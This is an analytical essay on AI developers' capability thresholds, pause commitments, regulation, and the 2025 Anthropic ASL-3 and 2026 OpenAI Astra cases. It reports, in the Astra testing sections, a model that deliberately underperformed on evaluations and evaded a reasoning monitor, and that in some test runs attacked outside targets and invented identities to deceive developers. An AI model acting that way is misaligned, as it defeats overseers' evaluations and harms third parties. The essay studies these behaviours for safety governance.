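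A short delay may also cost less than it does in the payoff table. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 percent after the announcement. This is weak evidence, because Amodei announced other things in the same essay and Anthropic could keep selling its existing models. The delay was for at least six weeks, but some safeguards could take years to develop. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable.

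These delays suggest that a promise to pause might have had more force than Williams and Freund thought. But they are a poor substitute for such a promise, because the company chooses when to stop, for how long, and what counts as enough progress to resume.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind say about careless rivals

Under a marginal risk clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may also relax its requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities in that area and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and conclude that relaxing its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

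Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* gives the company more freedom. It presents the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and whether Google DeepMind adopts them may depend on whether others do. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind doesn't promise to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the least careful company.

OpenAI's conditions are stricter, but they don't fix a flaw in reasoning about marginal risk. Suppose four companies have equally dangerous models. An attacker has a 10 percent chance of success if even one model is unprotected, and a 1 percent chance if all four are protected. If none of the companies has safeguards, each can truthfully claim that adding its own would make no difference, so the risk stays at 10 percent even though together they could reduce it to 1 percent. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would limit how far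 it could relax its safeguards, but a company only slightly more protective than a careless rival may still be dangerous.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code of practice all give a company's own framework legal weight. The table compares what happens under each once a model reaches a dangerous level the company has defined.

| Rules | What the company must do | Who can check | Maximum fine |
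|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Follow its published framework, including the safeguards it describes | Attorney general, with help from incident reports and protected whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same | A new state office; the attorney general enforces the law | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable under the company's criteria; otherwise add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model | The European Commission's AI Office, which can demand information and evaluate models | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

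The European rules come closest to requiring a halt. A company that signs the code commits not to continue developing or selling a model whose risk is unacceptable, though the company proposes the criteria for what is acceptable. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it.

A company can also rewrite its framework as a threshold approaches. California requires it to publish a material change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but doesn't require approval. The document with legal force may also be separate from the company's best-known framework. Anthropic has a *Frontier Compliance Framework* for its legal duties, and OpenAI has its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic could therefore drop its implied promise to pause from one document without changing the other.

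The fines matter less than the publicity. If one point in the payoff table is worth $1 billion, a penalty has to exceed $2 billion to make a developer halt. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. A European fine for a company with $100 billion in turnover could reach $3 billion, which would be enough if the company were certain to pay it, but a 50 percent chance of paying would reduce the expected fine to $1.5 billion. The threat of losing the European market could have a much larger effect than the fine.

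The US federal government has so far relied on cooperation. An executive order in June 2026 told agencies to develop a classified test for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government confidential access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, according to Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). Unusually, the government sets this threshold, so a company can't rewrite it. But the programme is voluntary, and outsiders can't assess the threshold because it is secret.

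### Three proposals in Congress

As of early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

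- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

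Whether the government must approve a model or can only block it matters most when the test results are ambiguous. If a company needs approval, it can't release a model that nobody can show to be safe or dangerous until the government decides. If the government can only block releases, the company can presumably release the model unless officials find enough evidence to stop it. Requiring approval therefore prevents more dangerous releases but also delays more harmless ones.

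Approval before release wouldn't stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. Evaluators inside the company could notice such use before release. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If models' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow 32-fold in that time.

A federal power to block models would change American companies' incentives, because a competitor couldn't gain by ignoring a threshold that the regulator enforced on everyone, but it wouldn't bind developers abroad. The companies now support some outside control. In June, OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Amodei wants legislation to cover risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on self-improvement, and the pace of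 frontier development. He has suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, Nolan reports. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, which may be shorter because its competitors don't have to wait.

### Altman and Brockman's agreed limits

On the day Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a way for companies to slow down together. According to Lotz, they want evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and shared safety standards for more powerful models. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested yardstick is perplexity, Pachocki's measure.

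If the companies are in an assurance game, such an agreement could be enough to make them all stop, because each would prefer to stop as long as the others did. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would also need a way to detect cheating and a penalty large enough to deter it.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier and more detailed proposal, would have a developer pause certain work if its model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities. Other developers would be told about the result and pause related work too, and all would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. The paper describes several ways to organise this, from public pressure on companies to a legal duty to pause. Because its competitors would also pause, a company that reported a dangerous model would lose much less ground to them and so have less incentive to hide that the model had crossed a threshold. However, a company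 that was far behind might welcome the chance to stop the leader.

Altman and Brockman haven't set a first limit, chosen who would judge the safeguards, or specified what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic had already said a credible pause would need, among other things, several leading developers in different countries, rules for starting and ending it, and someone to oversee it. Each company would also have to be able to check that the others had stopped.

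Companies probably can't do all of this without governments. Competitors that agree to hold back their products could break antitrust law, and companies have little power to punish one another. A limit that only American companies accepted would also let Chinese developers catch up, giving each American company more reason to leave. The companies could start with a smaller agreement, for example by letting the same outside evaluators inspect all of their largest training runs. They could then find out, before any of them has to give up a lead, whether they can detect cheating.

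## Two thresholds that fired: Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026

Companies have acted on several capability thresholds since 2025, and two cases are documented well enough to check against the four conditions. In May 2025, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 without determining whether the model needed them. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's highest danger level for hacking, and released it two days later.

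### Why Anthropic acted without a verdict

Every earlier Claude model had the protections of AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) in Anthropic's policy, which were security against opportunistic theft and training to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. A model reached the relevant threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

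The company announced the change on 22 May 2025, according to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025). *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post written as the news broke, reports that safety evaluators had found Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons. After its evaluations, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, only ASL-2 protections, so the trigger applied to only one of two models from the same generation.

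Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 before determining whether the model needed it. When Anthropic released the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it thought a model in the near future might need ASL-3, and acting early let it test and refine the safeguards before they were necessary. It ruled out the need for anything stronger than ASL-3.

Anthropic's policy arguably required this step, although Anthropic presented it as a cautious choice that the policy allowed. By Anthropic's own summary, the company had to apply the higher standard if a model reached a threshold, or if it hadn't yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one. A company that can't tell whether a model needs ASL-3 hasn't shown that the model is far below the threshold. The burden of proof was therefore on the developer, and an inconclusive test was enough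 to trigger the higher standard.

Anthropic added that it might remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. More than a year later, it still couldn't say with full confidence whether a much stronger model had crossed the threshold, and it kept the protections in place.

### What Anthropic had ready

Anthropic had published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, seven months before it needed them, and its teams were already building the safeguards. The non-binding plans described four layers of protection against misuse: checks on who gets access, classifiers that scan prompts and replies in real time, slower classifiers that check for misuse afterwards, and a procedure for fixing jailbreaks quickly.

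The safeguards that Anthropic switched on in May 2025 largely followed this plan. Their narrow aim was to stop people from getting extended help with a weapon from start to finish. Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks and expected people to find new ones. It didn't try to block jailbreaks that work on only one question, or single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. It also exempts some users from the classifiers' restrictions on output.

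Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. For example, two people have to authorise access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved software. Both ideas were in the October plan. Anthropic also limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which wasn't in the plan. It called its limits preliminary, but the method works even after an attacker has broken in. In a hypothetical case, an attacker could copy 1 terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. At 10 megabits per second, copying them would take more than nine days, which gives the company time to notice.

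Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) confirms that the company began this work to prepare for later models, although Sonnet 3.7 didn't require it. Seven months is slightly longer than the six months allowed for building safeguards in the earlier example of a safety buffer. Anthropic could release Opus 4 without delay because it had started before any test result required it to.

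The useful warning came from Anthropic's staff, who judged that the next model or the one after might be dangerous. The company's formal warning system deserves less of the credit. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish the safety buffer its first policy required. It couldn't predict buffers with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques.

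Anthropic also made the standard easier to meet. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the announcement, it changed a footnote that defined which attackers ASL-3 security had to stop. The footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and defending against these insiders is hard. But an employee with good access is among the people most likely to steal a model, and the timing suggests that Anthropic might not have met the old standard.

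### Astra from first warning to release

OpenAI's case is harder to follow because two events overlapped: the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and, a few weeks later, the finding that a different model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. The table separates their effects as far as OpenAI's accounts allow.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| July | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, until each was secure | Break-in |
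| After the break-in | Paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's | Break-in |
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out Critical; paused Astra work that didn't meet new security rules | Threshold |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest reinforcement learning run and many Astra workloads were still on hold | Both |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements | Both |
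| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical | Threshold |
| 3 September | Released Astra as GPT-6 Astra, with restricted access to its advanced cyber abilities | Threshold |

OpenAI reached its first conclusion on the evening of 6 August, after a few days of test results, and published it the next day. Help Net Security pointed out in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* that OpenAI hadn't yet classified the model. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that OpenAI had also told the White House it planned to delay the release.

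The whole sequence from first warning to public release took 27 days.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model turns known flaws in part of a web browser into working attacks. It did so even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried, so the benchmark could no longer measure how capable the model was. Some of the score probably came from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw and used that.

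OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

The best evidence came from laboratory trials on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, then supervised it but weren't allowed to offer ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Astra, which could use up to 64 helper agents, broke out of a widely used browser's defences after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra took less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's access to full control of a hardened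 operating system.

It is less clear whether this meets the written definition, which has two alternative conditions. The first requires exploits for "many" hardened systems, but the expert trials OpenAI describes cover one browser and one operating system. The second requires novel attacks on hardened targets, but Irregular, the outside security company, observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

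OpenAI doesn't say which condition Astra met, only that its investigation as a whole led it to conclude that the model had reached the threshold. It therefore treated an ambiguous case cautiously. By contrast, it had treated Sol as below the threshold, although critics thought Sol's part in the Hugging Face break-in already met the definition.

Still, OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a verdict in 25 days, while Anthropic has never settled the question for Opus 4. The main reason is probably that an expert can run an exploit in a laboratory and see clearly whether it works, without harming anyone, but nobody can check a model's help with a biological weapon that way.

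A clean result on the same tests may now be weaker evidence of safety for Astra's successors. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85 to 69 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of its deliberate mistakes. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to underperform and hide it. However, Astra underperformed only when instructed to, and a model hiding its abilities wouldn't have produced the exploits that earned Astra a Critical rating.

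### What the threshold caused

The longest interruptions to OpenAI's work began with the break-in. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* says that the models responsible had been set to refuse fewer cyber requests for the test, and OpenAI has stated repeatedly that Astra wasn't one of them. OpenAI had begun slowing its research before it announced anything about Astra. One of its engineers mentioned the slowdown at a security conference earlier that week.

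OpenAI has described the connection between the Hugging Face incident and its response in different ways. On 18 August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Two weeks later, it wrote that it had paused training after the incident to strengthen its infrastructure. Both statements can be true, because the safeguards cover more than the pause. But the two-week pause was a response to an incident, so it shouldn't count as an example of a capability threshold working.

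The threshold had narrower effects. OpenAI had begun the new monitoring of training and evaluations after the break-in, and after 7 August it extended that monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It also applied its strictest security rules to Astra and to all other cyber-related work, and paused whatever didn't comply. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads were still paused. OpenAI reported that the new security standards as a whole had caused great cost and delays to its research.

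The threshold also shaped the release. OpenAI prepared partly by training Astra to refuse cyber jailbreaks, which raised its refusal rate in tests from 59 to 91.5 percent. Half the test prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used in training, so it is less likely that Astra had simply learned the test. OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers, with vetted defenders to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. When asked to build an attack that demonstrates a flaw, Astra completes 2.4 percent of the tasks with its standard safeguards and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue access.

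Like Anthropic, OpenAI didn't apply the stronger protections to every new model. Later in September, it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, rated both High, and gave them the safeguards it had used for the previous generation.

Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have gone as far without the break-in. Its engineers had already been isolating systems and extending monitoring for some time when the Astra results arrived. Without that head start, the same finding might have led to a longer delay or weaker safeguards. Staff and executives would also have been harder to persuade to accept the delay based on a test score alone. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who thought the Hugging Face incident had started a broader shift in how AI companies approach scaling.

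### The written rule and OpenAI's conduct

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains several commitments that apply to a Critical model. OpenAI kept some of them more clearly than others.

| What the framework provides | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold | Strengthened its cyber safeguards with each release from February; started the strictest internal controls in August |
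| Apply extra safeguards during development to models that have reached Critical or are forecast to | Did so from 7 August, before the formal finding |
| Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard | Paused Astra work that broke the new rules and held the largest run; continued smaller training |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a promise) | Announced a revision on 18 August and released Astra under the existing thresholds |

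The dispute is about the requirement to halt. OpenAI can argue that it complied fully, because the rule applies once a model reaches Critical, and OpenAI didn't conclude until 1 September that Astra had reached it. By then it had written its new requirements and put them in place for the large run. On this reading, the requirement to halt never took effect, and OpenAI's pauses in August went beyond what the rule required.

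This reading makes the rule very weak, because Astra didn't become dangerous only when OpenAI finished its assessment on 1 September. If "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold, as it did in effect under Anthropic's policy, the halt should have begun on 7 August and lasted until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard, which its framework lacked. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had defined and started to implement stronger requirements over the preceding weeks, while smaller training and evaluations continued. So it probably trained Astra for at least part of August without a complete standard. Some of that work was necessary to test the safeguards, but the framework makes no exception for it.

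eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* describes the pause as narrower than the word implies. It also argues that OpenAI's capabilities had outrun its own systems for detecting trouble. Axios cautions that a temporary pause may not be enough. It quotes Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, as saying that researchers inside the labs were worried because the problem seemed more widespread and longer-term than they had first thought.

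A more basic criticism dates from the framework's publication in April 2025. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new version better than the old one but "underspecified" and not much of a commitment, because it generally didn't state how confident the company had to be that its safeguards worked. The Astra case supports this criticism. OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, which relied on an internal report that OpenAI published only in summary. Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI did a lot of work, but they can't compare it with a standard set beforehand.

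OpenAI had time to define its Critical safeguards. It had treated a model as High in cybersecurity since February, six months before the Astra finding. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but it still had not defined those safeguards.

OpenAI still behaved better than a sceptic might have predicted. It announced an unwelcome finding within a day, delayed a valuable product and accepted a classification it could have contested. Axios suggested that this could be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber concerns. Less than six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause.

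### What outside testers found

Before Astra's release, four private companies tried to jailbreak it and were told which of its defences had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's automated search found some jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added fixes. The search had privileged access to Astra's reasoning and internal policies, which made such jailbreaks easier to find than they would be for a customer.

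The results on Astra's behaviour were more worrying. AISI gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. For example, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to deceive the project's developers. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Even at the lower rate, a company that ran 1,000 such exercises could expect about four attacks.

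Astra had shown no such behaviour in OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident. AISI's result suggests that the improvement didn't fully carry over to a somewhat different situation. However, Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and AISI doesn't know how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the result is much less alarming.

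The testers had little time. Apollo Research had three days. In its tests, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on its reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. AISI couldn't complete its tests of how well monitors catch Astra when it works as an agent. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised its system card to stress that the absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

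When OpenAI released Astra, it therefore had fairly good information about the model's capabilities, but less about how the model would behave. It acknowledged that day that Astra had become harder to monitor. Astra has since succeeded on AISI's hardest cyber range, which supports the capability finding. The cyber safeguards were switched off for that test, so the result doesn't show whether they would have stopped an attacker.

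### The two cases against the four conditions

Both companies could see the threshold approaching for about half a year. Anthropic used that time to build the safeguards it would need. OpenAI improved its defences against misuse by customers but left its research systems exposed, and had to fix the weakness after its own models exploited it. Anthropic also had the easier task, because it needed filters and better security for a finished model, whereas OpenAI had to secure a model it was still training.

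| Condition | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definable in advance | Partly. The policy named the user and the weapons but not how much help was significant. | Partly. The framework named the abilities but not how many systems were "many". |
| Reliably measurable | No. Anthropic never established whether Opus 4 had crossed. | Mostly. Experts watched working attacks, but Irregular saw none on fully hardened targets. |
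| Detectable before the crossing | Probably. Anthropic expected a model like this and acted before anyone could show a crossing. | Weakly. OpenAI had a High rating as a warning from February, but discovered the possible crossing after a few days of tests on Astra itself. |
| Tied to a feasible response | Yes, against attackers outside the company, after Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders. | Partly. OpenAI could restrict access and pause work, but wrote its Critical standard late and found Astra harder to monitor. |

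## How much damage each failed condition does

Anthropic's trigger worked in 2025 even though its tests never gave a verdict, so some failures are easier to live with than others.

A trigger can fail in five ways. The policy may leave out the danger, the tests may underestimate the model, the warning may come too late, nobody may have an adequate safeguard, or the company may not carry out the response. The damage from each failure depends on whether anyone would notice it, whether caution could make up for it, whether it makes people feel safer than they are, and whether it stops other parts of the trigger from working.

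### A ranking of the five failures

The table runs from the most damaging failure to the least.

| Failure | Would anyone notice? | Can caution make up for it? | False reassurance | What else it disables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company doesn't carry out the response | Sometimes | No | Strong | Makes all the earlier work useless |
| The policy leaves out the danger | Rarely, until harm occurs | A little, through open-ended testing | Strong | Testing, warning and response for that danger |
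| No adequate safeguard exists | Yes, if anyone checks | Only by halting | Moderate | The response; it also distorts testing |
| Tests underestimate the model | Rarely | Largely, through an earlier alarm | Strong | Warning and response |
| The warning comes too late | Usually | Yes, through a larger buffer or a halt | Slight | The response, until safeguards are ready |

Failure to carry out the response ranks highest because halting is the fallback for many other failures. A company that is willing to stop can cope with a late warning or a missing safeguard, but one that isn't will ignore a danger even when good tests reveal it. Preparation affects that willingness. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that Anthropic once promised to manage its finances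 so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic later removed that promise but still promised to pause.

A danger that the policy leaves out never triggers the policy. This failure ranks lower only because the policy may still work for other dangers. Precise numbers can hide it. According to a 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, xAI's framework required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. xAI didn't tie either limit to a threat scenario or to particular safeguards, so a model could meet both and still be dangerous.

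A missing safeguard is easier to spot, since anyone can read a policy and see that it doesn't specify one. But it can also bias the tests by giving the developer a strong reason not to declare that a model has crossed the threshold. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that he felt enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

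Tests that underestimate a model give no sign that they have failed. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "evaluation deception" for results that are valid in a narrow test but that people treat as evidence of broader safety. Underestimation does less damage than a missing safeguard because a developer can compensate by setting the threshold to trigger earlier or by acting when the results are unclear. A late warning does the least damage because the company knows that it has a dangerous model and can hold it back, unless the harm has already happened, as when the weights have been stolen.

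This order is debatable. Someone who trusts companies to halt would rank missing safeguards near the bottom. If models learn to hide their abilities, failed measurement should rank nearer the top, because a model that underperforms on a hard test could also underperform on the easier test that triggers an early warning.

### Multiplying the links

Suppose a trigger has four links: definition, measurement, warning and response, where the response must both exist and be carried out. If each holds 80 percent of the time and they fail independently, all four hold

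0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41,

or 41 percent of the time. A trigger can therefore fail more often than it works even though each part looks fairly reliable.

Now suppose the links hold 90, 60, 70 and 50 percent of the time, in the same order. The whole chain then holds about 19 percent of the time. Improving the response, the weakest link, from 50 to 70 percent raises the total to 26 percent, while perfecting the definition, the strongest link, raises it only to 21 percent. All these figures are invented, and they treat each link as either working or failing, whereas a real filter might stop most attackers and miss a few. But they illustrate why companies shouldn't put most of their effort into improving the part they already do best, unless the weak part is far harder to improve.

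Without the assumption of independence, a chain of four links at 80 percent could hold anywhere from 20 to 80 percent of the time. If no two links ever fail in the same case, their 20 percent failure rates add up to 80 percent, so the chain holds in only 20 percent of cases. If the links always fail together, the chain fails in 20 percent of cases and holds in 80 percent.

Real failures probably tend to happen together, because rapid progress makes tests go out of date, shortens the warning and leaves less time to build safeguards. Suppose progress is slow half the time and fast the other half. Each link holds 95 percent of the time in slow periods and 65 percent in fast ones, and failures are independent within each period. Each link still holds 80 percent of the time on average. The whole chain holds 81 percent of the time in slow periods and 18 percent in fast ones, or about 50 percent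 overall.

That is better than 41 percent, but the average is misleading if models mostly cross thresholds when progress is fast. If 80 percent of crossings happen in fast periods, the trigger works for only 31 percent of all crossings. A company that judged its trigger by its record in years of slow progress would be much too confident in it. In this example, slowing progress raises reliability more than repairing any single link, because it improves all four. Even a perfect response would raise the chain's reliability in fast periods only from 18 to 27 percent.

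The events of 2026 fit this pattern. OpenAI faced the Hugging Face break-in and the first warning about Astra within a few weeks of each other. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), Astra also needed stronger safeguards but was harder to monitor, which weakened one of them.

One link can also affect another directly. In the uneven example, suppose a company adopts a stricter response, which raises the response link from 50 to 70 percent. But the response is so costly that staff become reluctant to declare a crossing, and measurement falls from 60 to 40 percent. The chain then holds about 18 percent of the time, slightly less than before.

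### Which repairs can replace others

An earlier alarm can make up for poor measurement, but only if the response works. Suppose companies test 100 models and 10 are dangerous. The table compares two hypothetical alarm settings.

| | Late alarm | Early alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged, out of 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Harmless models flagged, out of 90 | 5 | 30 |
| Dangerous models made safe if the response works 80% of the time | 4.8 | 7.2 |
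| Dangerous models made safe if the response works 10% of the time | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Dangerous models made safe if there is no response | 0 | 0 |

The early alarm causes 25 more false alarms. That is about 10 for each additional model made safe with the good response, and more than 80 with the poor response. With no response, the early alarm adds false alarms without making any more models safe.

Restrictions can do harm even when the warning that prompted them is correct. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its restrictions would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix weaknesses in their own systems.

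An earlier alarm also helps when a safeguard is slow to build, as long as someone knows how to build it. It doesn't help much with a problem nobody can solve, such as protecting model weights from a state that makes stealing them a top priority. A halt can make up for both a late warning and a missing safeguard, but only if the company carries it out or an outside authority can force it to.

Cheap safeguards can make up for the widest range of other failures. A developer that can afford to leave a filter on all the time depends less on precise tests, early warning or a brave decision by its executives. Better tests make up for fewer failures, because measuring the wrong ability more accurately doesn't reveal the one that matters. Monitoring for incidents can partly make up for a bad definition, since it may reveal a danger that nobody listed, but only after the first incident has harmed someone.

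### Whether there is a chance to learn

The Hugging Face break-in exposed weaknesses that OpenAI could work on before the next major release. For harms of this size, a trigger can start out fairly weak and still become useful if people notice its failures and fix them.

A trigger may need to be much more reliable when the harm is irreversible. Suppose a trigger works 95 percent of the time, far better than in any of the examples above, and models cross dangerous thresholds ten times. The expected number of failures is 0.5, which society can probably tolerate if each failure costs a billion dollars and leads to a repair. But there is a 40 percent chance of at least one failure, and one may be enough for an irreversible catastrophe. To keep that chance below 1 percent, the trigger would have to work about 99.9 percent of the time. The required reliability could be lower because not every failed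 trigger would lead to a catastrophe, but nobody can say how much lower.

Irreversible harm also makes silent failures more serious. A company that discovers a missing safeguard before release can still act, but it might learn about an ability it missed only from a catastrophe. Collman and colleagues compare AI with cars, which were mass-produced for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. The delay led to many deaths, but society could survive it and learn from it.

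### The charge of unwarranted confidence

Collman and colleagues reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as of early 2025, and OpenAI's from December 2023. Writing for themselves and not for MIRI as a whole, they say a framework should estimate how likely the company is to overlook a dangerous ability, fail to detect one, or lack an adequate safeguard. It should then state how much risk remains and how much the company will accept. None of the five explains how to estimate these probabilities.

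They illustrate the problem by adding words to the companies' sentences. Where Google DeepMind describes protections for models that "pose risks of severe harm", they insert "we assess to" before "pose". The original wording covers every dangerous model, but the protections start only when the company recognises the danger. Reliability engineers prepare differently for hidden and evident failures, but the frameworks mostly prepare for evident ones. OpenAI's framework, for instance, let the company investigate and overrule an alarm it thought was false, but had no means of detecting a false all-clear.

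Much of this criticism has held up. Stelling and colleagues later found that none of twelve frameworks gave a probability of catastrophe. If the critics of OpenAI's rating of Sol are right, the company wrongly cleared a model that soon afterwards took part in a break-in. But companies have dealt with part of the problem by acting when they can't rule out a danger, as Anthropic did in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026. This protects against ambiguous test results, but not against tests that wrongly find no danger.

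Collman and colleagues were too pessimistic about filters. They wrote that protections against jailbreaks tend to collapse within minutes or days of a model's release, and saw no principled reason to expect this to change. Anthropic's later classifiers have held up much better, though expert teams can still bypass them.

They also want companies to publish rough numbers when they can't produce good ones. Even a guess at the chance of catastrophe through an unforeseen path would help, they argue, because 20 percent and 0.2 percent call for very different decisions. An estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and a company could choose a convenient one. Still, a published number would give outsiders something specific to challenge, which the phrase "acceptable risk" doesn't.

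Their broadest claim is that frontier AI could cause unlimited harm, up to the extinction of life on Earth, so addressing almost all catastrophic threats isn't enough. If so, a trigger with realistic links might reduce the risk, but it couldn't make development safe or justify going ahead. Someone who expects smaller, correctable harms can accept the same weak trigger as a reasonable start. The disagreement is mainly about how much harm would follow if a trigger failed.

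### Evidence that thresholds get safeguards built

The Frontier Model Forum's brief on thresholds makes the practical case for using them despite their faults. Dangers such as biological weapons may take a lot of time and money to address, so companies need to start early. Without a threshold set in advance, safety decisions may become ad hoc.

Anthropic's classifiers remain the best evidence that thresholds prompt companies to prepare. Karnofsky believes that the company wouldn't have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something much like its scaling policy. Engineers had to build the classifiers into production systems and keep them cheap, while other staff handled customers' complaints, decided who should get exemptions and made sure that partner companies ran the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities or disagreed about what was dangerous. The policy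 showed them all that the company's leaders wanted the work done.

Publishing the reasoning also had an effect. Anthropic wrote a public report on its ASL-3 safeguards. Karnofsky says that when staff later considered changing a safeguard, they often said they would have to explain the change in the next update.

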